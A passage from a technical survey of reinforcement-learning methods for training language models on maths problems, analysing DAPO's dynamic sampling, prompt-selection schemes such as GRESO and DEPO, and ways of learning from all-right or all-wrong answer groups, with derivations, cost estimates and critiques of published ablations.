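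The filter depends only on correctness, so it also discards all-correct groups whose rewards differ because of DAPO's length penalty. The penalty therefore affects training only in groups with both right and wrong answers.

### The gain on AIME 2024

DAPO's researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and then added one change at a time. Each score averages 32 attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024:

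| Configuration | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + leaving truncated answers out of the loss | 36 | +6 |
| + a higher upper clipping bound | 38 | +2 |
| + the penalty for overlong answers | 41 | +3 |
| + the token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Dynamic sampling gives the largest gain, 8 points, or between two and three more problems solved on average. The last two rows compare the full recipe with and without dynamic sampling, so they directly estimate how much the score would drop if it were removed. They don't measure how much it would add to plain GRPO. For example, the higher clipping bound keeps the model's answers more varied, which could change how many groups are mixed and therefore how much filtering helps. The five changes could be added in 120 different orders, and the table covers one. The 32 attempts per problem reduce the noise in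 each score but not the variation between training runs, and the researchers report no repeat runs.

They also tested dynamic sampling in a baseline setting, where the run with the filter reached the same performance in fewer training steps. This suggests that the filter speeds up learning rather than raising final performance. The ablation cannot be used to distinguish these effects because it doesn't report how many training steps or sampled answers were behind each score.

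### Refilling with fresh prompts

Discarding unanimous groups doesn't change the weight of medium-difficulty prompts in the objective, even though these prompts fill most of the batch because they supply most of the mixed groups.

Let m be the probability that a prompt's group is mixed, which is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, and let g be the update from one group. A unanimous group has g = 0, so the average update over all of a prompt's groups is m times the average over its mixed groups:

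$$\mathbb{E}[g]=m\;\mathbb{E}[g\mid\text{mixed}]$$

In a refilled batch, each prompt q supplies groups in proportion to its own m. The average update is therefore

$$\frac{\sum_q m_q\,\mathbb{E}[g_q\mid\text{mixed}]}{\sum_q m_q}=\frac{\sum_q \mathbb{E}[g_q]}{\sum_q m_q}$$

The numerator is the expected gradient without filtering, and the denominator, the average m, is the same for every prompt, so filtering multiplies the whole expected gradient by 1 divided by the average m.

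Suppose a training set has two prompts, with success rates of 50% and 5%, and groups of eight. The probability of a mixed group is 0.992 for the easier prompt and 0.337 for the harder one, so the easier prompt supplies about three-quarters of the refilled batch. But the average update from a mixed group is 2.97 times the average over all groups for the harder prompt, and only 1.01 times for the easier one. The two effects cancel, so both prompts contribute 1.5 times as much as they did originally.

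*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) states the same result as a corollary: filtering after sampling changes only the scale of GRPO's objective. Dynamic sampling therefore keeps GRPO's difficulty weights, including the extra weight on nearly solved prompts, or Dr. GRPO's flat weights if the trainer uses Dr. GRPO. The result requires a loss without a KL term, as in DAPO, and a reward that depends only on correctness.

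On average, dynamic sampling is equivalent to ordinary GRPO with a larger batch and a higher learning rate. Keeping the discarded groups would change only the size of the update, because their advantages are zero. Both the batch size and the learning-rate multiplier grow as the share of mixed groups falls. If 56% of groups are mixed, the expected update is 1.8 times as large as without the filter, and if 20% are mixed, it is five times as large. An optimizer such as Adam cancels much of this change in scale, but averaging over more mixed groups still reduces noise.

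### Resampling the same prompt

A trainer could instead stay with a prompt and draw new groups until one is mixed. Each prompt then fills exactly one place in the batch, however rarely it gives a mixed group, so its contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{m}$$

This divides the prompt's weight by its own chance of a mixed group instead of the average over all prompts. For groups of eight, the difficulty weights relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate are:

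| Success rate | GRPO, refill | GRPO, resample | Dr. GRPO, refill | Dr. GRPO, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.25 | 2.19 | 1 | 1.74 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 1.33 | 3.93 | 1 | 2.95 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1.41 | 18.1 | 1 | 12.8 |

Resampling strongly favours very easy and very hard prompts, and it introduces a difficulty bias into Dr. GRPO, which otherwise has none. When the model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, a mixed group nearly always contains exactly one correct answer, so GRPO multiplies the contrast between right and wrong answers by 0.33. For a prompt it answers correctly 50% of the time, the average multiplier for mixed groups is 0.47. Resampling therefore gives almost every prompt a similar multiplier, which brings the objective close to the log-odds objective obtained by dividing by the group variance.

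The distinction affects how to interpret the simulation by Bay and Yearick. Its "DAPO" arm raised the success rate of the hardest quarter of prompts fastest, ahead of GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Every simulated prompt is in every step, and the trainer redraws the unanimous groups, so this arm appears to resample the same prompt. If so, part of its speed on hard prompts comes from reweighting, and DAPO's own algorithm would not reproduce that part.

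Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, deliberately sample the same hard prompts more often. They want to maximize log p, where p is a prompt's success rate, and this requires weighting each prompt by 1/p. If every answer counts equally in the update, a trainer can do this by sampling answers in proportion to 1/p. A prompt with a 5% success rate would then get ten times as many answers as one with a 50% success rate. Xiong and colleagues consider this too aggressive, so one version of their method makes the number of answers proportional to 1/√p and multiplies the advantages by another 1/√p. Compared with the 50% prompt, the 5% prompt then gets about 3.2 times as many answers, and the multiplier on its advantages is also about 3.2 times as large.

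Another version keeps sampling until it collects K correct answers, the stopping rule that Davis and Recht had analysed. Both versions add weight only to hard prompts, unlike resampling until a group is mixed. Xiong and colleagues report that training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same total number of sampled answers.

### The cost of one mixed group

If a group is mixed with probability m, the trainer samples an average of 1/m groups per prompt to get a mixed one. With a 10% success rate and groups of eight answers, m is 0.57, so the trainer needs about 1.76 groups, or 14 answers.

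Sampling one answer at a time and stopping as soon as both outcomes have appeared takes fewer. With probability p, the first answer is right and the trainer waits 1/(1 − p) more answers on average for a wrong one. With probability 1 − p, the first is wrong and the wait is 1/p. The total is

$$1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 per mixed group | Answers, in groups of 8 | Answers, one at a time |
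|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 8.1 | 3 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.76 | 14.0 | 10.1 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 2.97 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 12.9 | 103.6 | 100 |

Stopping early saves least on prompts that need the most samples, because at a 1% success rate nearly all the samples are drawn while waiting for the first correct answer. It also leaves only one answer of whichever kind arrived last, which makes the contrast between correct and incorrect answers noisier. Because the stopping rule depends only on correctness, the contrast is still right on average, but the prompt's weight changes with the number of samples drawn.

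For a whole batch, refilling requires fewer answers than resampling. In the example with success rates of 50% and 5%, refilling takes 1.5 groups for each mixed one, while resampling takes 2.0. The gap grows with the number of extreme prompts, and resampling never finishes on a prompt the model cannot solve unless the trainer sets a limit. If 44% of groups of eight are unanimous, as estimated for Big-Math, refilling requires 1.8 times as many answers as plain GRPO. Bay and Yearick's simulation used 3.5 times as many, with the extra sampling concentrated on extreme prompts.

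Dynamic sampling requires a similar increase in generated answers in language-model runs. Okonkwo and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models for 300 updates and found that dynamic sampling generated 2.94 times as many answers as GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.41 times as many with the 7-billion-parameter one. The increase also grows during a run. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in *Act Only When It Pays*, the share of mixed groups fell to around 20% late in training. At that share, dynamic sampling needs about five times as many answers per update as GRPO.

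### Faster per step, slower per answer

Whether dynamic sampling speeds up training depends on whether progress is measured per update or per sampled answer. Every update contains a full set of mixed groups, so progress per update improves. In Okonkwo and colleagues' tests, average accuracy after 300 updates was 1.7 points higher than with GRPO for the smaller model and 1.6 points higher for the larger. But GRPO had sampled far fewer answers by then. With the smaller model, GRPO could have made almost 900 updates with the number of answers that dynamic sampling used for 300.

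If dynamic sampling needs 1.8 times as many answers per update, it reduces the total number of answers sampled only when it cuts the number of updates by more than 44%. If it needs five times as many, the cut must exceed 80%. Filtering adds no information to the answers already sampled, so any saving would have to come from using a larger batch, and doubling the batch size rarely cuts the number of updates by more than half. Dynamic sampling does save computation by not running the update on unanimous groups.

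DAPO gives a different reason to expect little delay. When the trainer waits for every answer to finish, a few very long answers determine the wait, so generating more answers in parallel may add little to it. DAPO reports that total training time barely changed, and that convergence took less time because it required fewer steps. This argument holds only while the hardware has spare capacity, and it concerns elapsed time rather than the amount of computation.

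Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, measured a much larger delay. Sampling took 192 seconds per step with DAPO and 104 with GRPO. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps took 905 GPU-hours with DAPO and 528 with GRPO.

### Choosing prompts before sampling

The trainer can avoid most of this extra sampling if it can predict which groups will be unanimous. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), for instance, uses a small predictive model to choose prompts without generating any answers beyond those used in training. Such methods differ mainly in where the prediction comes from.

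Zheng and colleagues use each prompt's history. In their GRPO run, over 90% of the prompts with a unanimous group in a given pass had already had one in an earlier pass. Their method, GRESO, counts the unanimous groups z that a prompt has produced in a row and skips the prompt with probability

$$1-p_e^{\,z}$$

where pₑ is an exploration rate. With pₑ = 0.5, the trainer samples the prompt half the time after one unanimous group and an eighth of the time after three. GRESO keeps separate rates for all-right and all-wrong prompts and adjusts them so that about a quarter of the sampled groups are unanimous, with twice as many all-wrong as all-right ones. It also draws smaller batches when the buffer is nearly full.

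Zheng and colleagues compared it with dynamic sampling on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy, dynamic sampling | Accuracy, GRESO | Hours, dynamic sampling | Hours, GRESO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4% | 48.5% | 52.6 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.0% | 60.5% | 101.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8% | 57.5% | 178.0 | 88.3 |

The hours cover 1,000 steps, while the accuracies come from the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks. Accuracy hardly changes, and training time falls by 28% to 50%. Part of the saving comes from the smaller top-up batches, which would also speed up ordinary dynamic sampling. A later version of *Act Only When It Pays* adds models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest reduction it reports in total training time is still half. Okonkwo and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off, with GRESO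 using about 30% fewer answers than dynamic sampling but scoring 0.5 to 0.7 points lower.

A method based on history has no data about a prompt until it has sampled that prompt at least once. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that the compute used for these early samples is part of the total for training.

Zhao and colleagues avoid waiting for each prompt's history by predicting difficulty from its text. Their method, DEPO, trains a small BERT encoder alongside the language model to predict the share of correct answers, using the results of GRPO's own groups. After 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, the trainer samples only prompts with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%. Because the encoder reads the question, it can also score prompts that the model has never attempted. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

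| Method | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| Polaris (offline pruning) | 38.7% | 584 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO in place of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

Replacing dynamic sampling with DEPO cut computation by 41% and raised accuracy by half a point. But the comparison doesn't include a run with DAPO's other changes and no prompt selection, so we cannot tell how much of the 40.3% is due to DEPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO beat GRPO by 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the training set. The gain was smallest on DAPO's own training problems, where fewer prompts were extreme.

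In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models to reason about images and choose prompts by a score instead of a cut-off. The score adds p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's success rate, to a measure of how much the answers' reasoning differs. The first term is highest when p is 50%. They sample part of each batch in proportion to this score and the rest uniformly, so every prompt could still be selected.

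The diversity term is harder to justify than the variance term. Eight correct answers that use eight different methods would score well on diversity but still give no reward gradient. Keeping the scores up to date also takes a lot of compute, because the trainer periodically samples new answers to every prompt in the training set. For a set of 15,000 prompts, about the size Leng and colleagues used, sampling eight answers per prompt would produce 120,000 answers per refresh. With batches of 256 prompts, that is about as many answers as 59 training steps would produce.

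Offline pruning removes very easy and very hard prompts before training or between stages. The selection then stays fixed while the model changes, so a prompt that has become easy remains in the set until the next round of pruning. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, Polaris, which uses offline pruning, required 11% more compute than GRPO and improved accuracy by 0.8 points.

### Selection changes the objective

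Unlike dynamic sampling, all these methods reweight prompts. Okonkwo and colleagues show that sampling a prompt with probability w multiplies its difficulty weight by w. With the large-group form of GRPO, uniform sampling gives a prompt with a 5% success rate 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, and sampling in proportion to p(1 − p) reduces this to 0.44 times. If DEPO's predictions were perfect, a prompt with a success rate above 80% or below 20% would have no weight. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their band also discards prompts that would have given mixed groups.

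Okonkwo and colleagues use this effect deliberately. Their sampler, ARCUS, keeps a running estimate of each prompt's success rate and favours prompts near a target rate. The target moves towards harder prompts as long as the predicted share of mixed groups stays close to its maximum. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ARCUS scored 37.6% and used 1.25 times as many answers as GRPO, while dynamic sampling scored 36.5% and used 2.94 times as many. A version of ARCUS that sampled no more answers than GRPO scored 37.0%. These results come from an unreviewed preprint, but they suggest that dynamic sampling's advantage depends on which prompts its mixed groups come from, as well as on the groups being mixed.

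### The risk of losing hard prompts

Discarding a prompt after one all-wrong group is risky because a small sample is weak evidence of whether the model can solve it. Xiong and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on part of the Open-R1 problem set. A single attempt was correct 26.5% of the time, but the model solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Many problems with no correct answers in a small group therefore have a low but nonzero success rate.

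Xiong and colleagues also object to DAPO's filter because a model never learns to solve hard prompts if the trainer systematically discards them. This objection applies to pruning but not to dynamic sampling as DAPO describes it, which never discards a prompt permanently. A prompt with a 1% success rate produces a mixed group of eight about once in 13 passes, and the filter keeps that group. If progress on other prompts raises the rate to 10%, more than half of the passes produce a mixed group.

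A rule that never permanently excludes a prompt can still sample it very rarely. Under GRESO with pₑ fixed at 0.5, a prompt that has produced five all-wrong groups in a row is next sampled after 32 passes on average. If its success rate stays at 10%, the trainer samples it in about 24% of passes over a long run. At 5%, unanimous groups are so common that the gaps between samples keep growing and this share falls towards zero. The effect is limited in practice because runs last for few passes and GRESO adjusts pₑ. In one of Zheng and colleagues' runs, pₑ for hard prompts fell at first and then rose as the model improved. They skip prompts at random instead of deleting them because about 20% of prompts that had once given a unanimous group later gave a mixed one.

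Estimates of the success rate need a similar safeguard. After eight wrong answers, the raw estimate for a prompt is zero, and a rule that samples only prompts of medium difficulty would never sample that prompt again to correct the estimate. Xiong and colleagues start each estimate from a prior and give older results less weight. With a uniform prior, eight failures give an estimate of 10% rather than zero, so the prompt remains in use.

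It is less clear how much dropping hard prompts hurts a model. In the experiments on MATH subsets described earlier, training only on problems that the base model had failed eight times barely changed the Qwen models' accuracy. Dropping such problems may therefore do little harm in a short run. It could do more harm in a longer run, because some of the hard prompts in Zheng and colleagues' training set became solvable only in later passes, and a few of them eventually became easy.

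## Learning from unanimous groups

GRPO gets no reward gradient from a unanimous group, where the answers are all right or all wrong, because it compares each answer only with the others in the group. Several methods keep these groups and compare the answers with something else, such as the model's past success rate on the prompt, a fixed number, or the model's uncertainty at each token. Others add a second reward that can differ between the answers.

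### A baseline remembered from earlier steps

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a running estimate v of the success rate on every prompt and use it as the baseline. Their method, SPO, normally samples one answer per prompt, so it needs no groups. The tracker stores discounted counts of right and wrong answers, n₊ and n₋. If r is the new answer's reward, 0 or 1, the advantage and the update to the tracker are

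$$A=r-v,\qquad n_+\leftarrow\rho\,n_++r,\qquad n_-\leftarrow\rho\,n_-+(1-r),\qquad v\leftarrow\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}$$

The factor ρ lies between 0.875 and 0.96. It is smaller when the model has changed more since it last answered the prompt, so the tracker gives old results less weight. The first estimate for each prompt comes from eight answers generated before training.

Xu and Ding also describe a version of SPO that samples several answers to a prompt and scores them all against the same v. If v is 0.2, each of eight answers gets an advantage of −0.2 when all are wrong and +0.8 when all are right. SPO then subtracts the mean advantage of the whole batch and divides by the standard deviation. If the batch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the two advantages become −0.5 and +2.

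These groups account for a smaller share of the expected gradient than of the sampled groups. If v is accurate, unanimous groups of eight supply at most about 5% of the expected gradient at any success rate, as in the earlier example with the true p as the baseline.

Xu and Ding expect a larger benefit from lower noise. For p = 0.1 and groups of eight, they estimate that GRPO's gradient has 1.97 times the variance of SPO's. Most of this ratio comes from treating unanimous groups as a loss of batch size. But those groups add no noise, and the larger updates from mixed groups make up for their missing signal. If the gradients of single answers are equally long and unrelated, GRPO's squared noise relative to its signal is only about 1.17 times SPO's. SPO may gain more from prompt variety, since 2,048 answers can cover 2,048 prompts instead of 256.

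They trained Qwen3-8B with SPO and with GRPO to solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter, with 2,048 answers per step for each method. On five competition benchmarks, a single answer was right only slightly more often with SPO (56.0%) than with GRPO (55.7%). The gap was larger for the most common of 32 answers, which was right 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO.

SPO also samples prompts in proportion to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, so a prompt with a 5% success rate gets about half the weight of one at 50%. GRPO with groups of eight gives the harder prompt 1.33 times the weight of the easier one. Extra emphasis on hard prompts therefore cannot explain SPO's gain. Removing the tracker sharply reduced accuracy on AIME 2025, but that run had no prompt-specific baseline, so it doesn't show that a remembered baseline beats a group mean.

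SPO still gives no useful signal on a prompt that the model has never solved. If all eight initial attempts fail, the baseline v starts at 0, so the next wrong answer gets an advantage of 0 − 0 = 0 before batch scaling.

Xu and Ding also report a 4.35-fold speedup in collecting answers, but this figure comes from a simulation. The trainer starts 48 attempts and keeps the first 24 to finish. If longer answers take more time to finish, this rule favours short ones.

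### A fixed reference

Bay and Yearick mention a simpler alternative to discarding unanimous groups, which is to score each answer against a constant. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, tested the "Sign" advantage:

$$A=2r-1$$

Every correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and every incorrect answer gets −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. These advantages are twice as large as those a baseline of 0.5 would give.

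They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps. The untrained model scored 25.5%:

| Advantage | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, divided by σ | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Sign | 73.8% | 85.8% |

The figures are averages over seven seeds, except those for Sign with groups of eight, which are averages over five. Nie and colleagues call the first method DrGRPO, although it divides by σ as GRPO does.

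To explain the gap, they point to the unanimous groups, which made up 69% of groups in one logged run with groups of four. They also derive the average update that all-wrong groups contribute under the Sign advantage:

$$(1-p)^G\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p=\frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}G$$

All-wrong groups therefore push the policy towards at least one success in G attempts. But averaged over all groups, the Sign update is 2∇p, because 0.5 is a constant baseline. Dr. GRPO's average update points in the same direction, so the fixed reference adds no expected signal that Dr. GRPO lacks. It spreads the signal over more groups and adds noise. At p = 0.05 with groups of four, and assuming unrelated gradients of equal norm, the Sign advantage has about four times RLOO's ratio of squared noise to squared signal.

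The very small batches probably explain part of the 45-point gap. The logged run had only four groups per step, and on average about 1.2 of them were mixed. Its score rose by 53 points when the group size doubled, which left Sign only 4 points ahead. The untrained score is also low for a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, so some of the gain may come from learning the answer format the checker accepts.

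Sign could also have benefited from a larger step size, since all methods used the same learning rate. To address this, Nie and colleagues use a third method, TASA, which has a smaller expected update than the group-mean method but still gives nonzero advantages in unanimous groups. TASA scored 45.9% with groups of four. This makes step size alone an unlikely explanation, but the result may not hold with the hundreds of prompts per step that are common in larger runs.

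### The uncertainty of each token

RL-ZVP, which Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose, keeps GRPO's advantages in mixed groups. In unanimous groups, it gives each token an advantage based on the entropy H, the model's uncertainty about which token to write at that position:

$$A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{all answers right}\\[2pt]-\alpha\,(\max_k H_k-H_t) & \text{all answers wrong}\end{cases}$$

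The constant α sets the strength, and the maximum is taken over the tokens of the same answer. For example, if α is 0.1 and an answer has three tokens with entropies of 2, 0.5 and 0, the tokens get advantages of +0.2, +0.05 and 0 in an all-right group, and 0, −0.15 and −0.2 in an all-wrong group. Le and colleagues argue that uncertain tokens often mark choices between lines of reasoning. They want right answers to strengthen those choices, and wrong answers to leave the model free to try them again.

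On average, the formula doesn't do this for prompts that the model always or never solves. The entropy at a position depends on the text so far and not on the token picked next. If the model always solves a prompt, the update from αH therefore averages to zero over fresh answers, for the same reason that a baseline's contribution does. If it never solves the prompt, the H term again averages to zero, but the maximum term does not. If we ignore the division by length, the remaining update makes answers that contain a position with very high entropy less likely, which works against the exploration Le and colleagues want. The average update can reflect correctness only on prompts that the model sometimes solves.

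### Added process and diversity rewards

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, get a signal from how far training has moved the model. For each token, they compare its probability under the current model with its probability under a frozen reference model:

$$s_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t),\qquad A_t^{\text{progress}}=0.2\cdot z(d\,s_t)$$

Here, in a unanimous group, d is +1 if the answers are right and −1 if they are wrong. The function z subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both taken over tokens at a similar stage of the group's answers. Mixed groups also keep GRPO's advantage, weighted by token entropy.

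When every answer in a group is correct, tokens whose probability has risen more than average get a positive advantage and the others get a negative one. When every answer is wrong, the signs reverse. Because z averages to zero, an all-correct group doesn't make its tokens more likely overall. It strengthens the largest changes training has already made, whether or not they helped. If the model and the reference are identical at the first step, every s is zero and the group still gives no signal.

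On five mathematics benchmarks, EP-GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy from 18.1% with GRPO to 22.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 27.1% to 30.3%. Only part of this gain comes from unanimous groups. In the 3B model, activating the signal in those groups added 1.0 point without the entropy weights and 2.4 with them. Yu and colleagues used one random seed.

A reward for varied text can also separate answers that are equally correct. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, use

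$$R=\delta R_{\text{acc}}+(1-\delta)R_{\text{div}}$$

where the diversity score measures how varied the vocabulary and structure of one answer's reasoning are. In a unanimous group, the accuracy reward is the same for every answer. Subtracting the mean removes it, and dividing by σ then cancels the weight 1 − δ:

$$A_i=\frac{R_{\text{div},i}-\mathrm{mean}(R_{\text{div}})}{\mathrm{std}(R_{\text{div}})}$$

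Normalization scales the diversity term to full strength in unanimous groups, however small its weight in the reward or the differences between the answers. When every answer is wrong, the update favours the answers that differ most from the rest.

Wang, Fan and colleagues reply that the diversity reward guides learning without changing the optimal policy, citing a 1999 result on reward shaping. But that result covers bonuses that cancel out over a complete attempt, which a diversity score doesn't do, so the more varied of two right answers gets a higher reward.

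They also report a correlation of 0.74 between diversity and accuracy, but this doesn't establish that rewarding diversity raises accuracy. Compared with plain GRPO after the same fine-tuning, the added reward improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all six tasks, by an average of 1.3 points. It helped the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks and hurt it on two, and average accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

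### Which answers gain probability

Penalizing wrong answers doesn't identify correct ones. If we treat the model as a softmax over complete answers, each with its own logit, the probability taken from one answer goes mostly to those the model already favours. At a 1% success rate, nearly all of those are wrong too. On a prompt the model never solves, the gradient from a constant penalty averages to zero.

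When every answer in a group is wrong, *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds correct solutions from a teacher model for the policy to learn from. Training on these solutions is equivalent to giving each of their tokens an advantage of +1. The method requires a teacher that can solve the problem.

Rewarding every right answer carries the opposite risk. It strengthens the sampled solutions at the expense of other correct ones, which could leave the model with fewer approaches. *EchoRL* reinforces less of each answer by selecting a section of a correct solution based on its entropy and using it as extra supervision. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead raises the sampling temperature on prompts that the model has answered correctly every time. This can produce some wrong answers, which make the group mixed again.

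The tests so far show little sign of lost variety, but they are limited. In Nie and colleagues' analysis, Sign raised pass@1 by 11.9 points and pass@100 by only 2.2, so it mostly raised the probability of solutions the model could already find. RL-ZVP's pass@8 was about 4 points higher than GRPO's on average, but eight attempts may be too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions.

### Comparison with dynamic sampling at equal cost

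Le and colleagues compared RL-ZVP with dynamic sampling in two ways, first limiting the number of sampled answers and then matching the number of updates. Accuracy here is the average over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Method | Answers relative to GRPO | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GRPO | 1.00 | 672 | 31.1% |
| | Dynamic sampling, limited answers | 1.00 | 320 | 30.6% |
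| | Dynamic sampling, equal updates | 2.45 | 672 | 32.9% |
| | RL-ZVP | 1.00 | 672 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 1.00 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| | Dynamic sampling, limited answers | 1.53 | 32 | 35.1% |
| | Dynamic sampling, equal updates | 5.29 | 1,056 | 49.6% |
| | RL-ZVP | 1.00 | 1,056 | 55.1% |

With the smaller model and the same number of sampled answers, RL-ZVP scores 3.3 points higher than dynamic sampling. On the three largest benchmarks, Minerva, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the lead is 1.7 points. Dynamic sampling scores slightly lower than plain GRPO under these conditions, as we would expect if its gains come from sampling more answers.

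The limited-answer run with the larger model is not a useful comparison. The base model solved only about 2% of problems at first, so dynamic sampling needed about 50 times as many prompts to fill a batch. The run ended after 32 updates, before it could benefit from the model's improvement. The run with equal updates is more informative, and RL-ZVP beat it by 5.5 points with less than a fifth as many answers.

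Other researchers, who were promoting rival methods, found smaller benefits. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to GRPO with a buffer that replays prompts. Scores on text, image and video tasks rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points for Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on answers from unanimous groups, which isolates this part of the method. RL-ZVP scored 3.2 points lower on average than the paper's own method, which replaces entropy with a token-level estimate of correctness.

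Neither result compares RL-ZVP with dynamic sampling at equal compute, and the evidence for the other methods is even weaker. Nie and colleagues leave the comparison with dynamic sampling to future work, Yu and colleagues ran no dynamic-sampling baseline, and Xu and Ding support their claim of greater efficiency with a formula for compute rather than a training run.

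## What training comparisons and published recipes show

Most of the experiments described so far test a new method in a set-up that its inventors chose. Four studies instead compare existing choices of divisor, in runs that range from 80 steps on a small model to 16,000 GPU-hours. On mathematics problems, they mostly find little difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation and the alternatives. But none reports retuning the learning rate after changing the divisor, which makes the results harder to interpret, whether or not they show a difference.

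### The learning-rate problem

In groups of eight with 0/1 rewards, removing the division by σ makes each group's update two to three times smaller. A run without the division may therefore learn more slowly just because it takes smaller steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive and tiny ones can make updates vanish.

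The Adam optimizer reduces this problem because it divides each parameter's step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so doubling every gradient barely changes the steps. But the scale still matters if the trainer caps the gradient's length. Suppose two batches give gradients of length 0.4 and 0.8 without dividing advantages by the reward standard deviation, and 0.8 and 1.6 with it. A cap of 1 shortens only the 1.6 gradient, so with the division the second batch's gradient is 1.25 times as long as the first's instead of twice as long. The scale also matters if the loss includes a KL penalty, because doubling the reward gradient halves the penalty's relative strength. And if the standard deviation shrinks during training, the updates grow until Adam's running average adjusts.

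A fair test would tune the learning rate for each divisor and compare the best runs. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) does something similar for batch size. It tuned the learning rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1,024 answers per batch, then compared three rules for adjusting it at 8,192 answers and chose to raise it with the square root of the batch size, from 10⁻⁶ to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶.

### A small model on GSM8K

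In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Yi Hou trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model on GSM8K for 80 steps, using 32 questions per step and eight answers per question. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% with two seeds, and a single run of standard GRPO scored 52.6%. The scores appear to come from 1,024 held-out questions, so Dr. GRPO's leads are about 3 and 18 questions. The two Dr. GRPO runs differ by 1.5 points, nearly as much as the larger lead of 1.8 points over standard GRPO.

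Dr. GRPO removes both the division by σ and the division by response length, so its lead over standard GRPO does not isolate the effect of σ. The right comparison is with the variant that replaces only the length division. Dr. GRPO had the highest average score of Hou's four variants, and the averages spanned 4 points, so removing the division by σ gained between 0 and 4 points in this test.

The learning rate made a much larger difference. Hou tried three values with standard GRPO, using one seed:

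| Learning rate | Accuracy after 80 steps |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 45.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 52.6% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 37.2% |

The run with the highest learning rate reached 47.8% at step 30 and then got worse. Hou used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for all the variants, so the tuning favoured standard GRPO, but Dr. GRPO still did at least as well.

The runs were also too short to reveal slow effects. In 80 steps, the model trained on 2,560 of the 6,400 questions in the training set. One of Hou's variants used MaxRL's divisor, but in the earlier GSM8K experiment, MaxRL overtook GRPO only after about thirty passes through the data.

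The prompt's wording mattered more than any divisor because it determined how many groups were mixed, meaning they contained both right and wrong answers. With instructions alone, the base model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, so more than 99% of groups would have been all wrong. Adding three worked examples raised its accuracy to 18.3%. Treating all questions as equally hard, Hou calculates that 80% of groups should then be mixed, but in the logs the share was 72% at the start of one run and 44% at the start of the other. Some questions are much easier or harder than average, and those produce more unanimous groups.

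### Easy problems and the batch standard deviation

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* compares divisors on easy and hard problems. Researchers at Alibaba and several universities trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 problems. The easy set came from GSM8K and the simplest level of MATH, and the hard set from DeepMath-103k, a larger and more difficult collection. Each step used 128 problems with eight answers per problem. All variants used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the published configuration allows up to 500 steps and lists one seed. The paper presents the results as smoothed curves, so exact effect sizes are hard to determine.

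In one experiment, researchers removed the division from batch-level normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. This made training more stable and improved accuracy on easy problems, but made little difference on hard ones. They explain that the model soon answers most easy problems correctly, so the standard deviation becomes small and dividing by it makes the updates too large.

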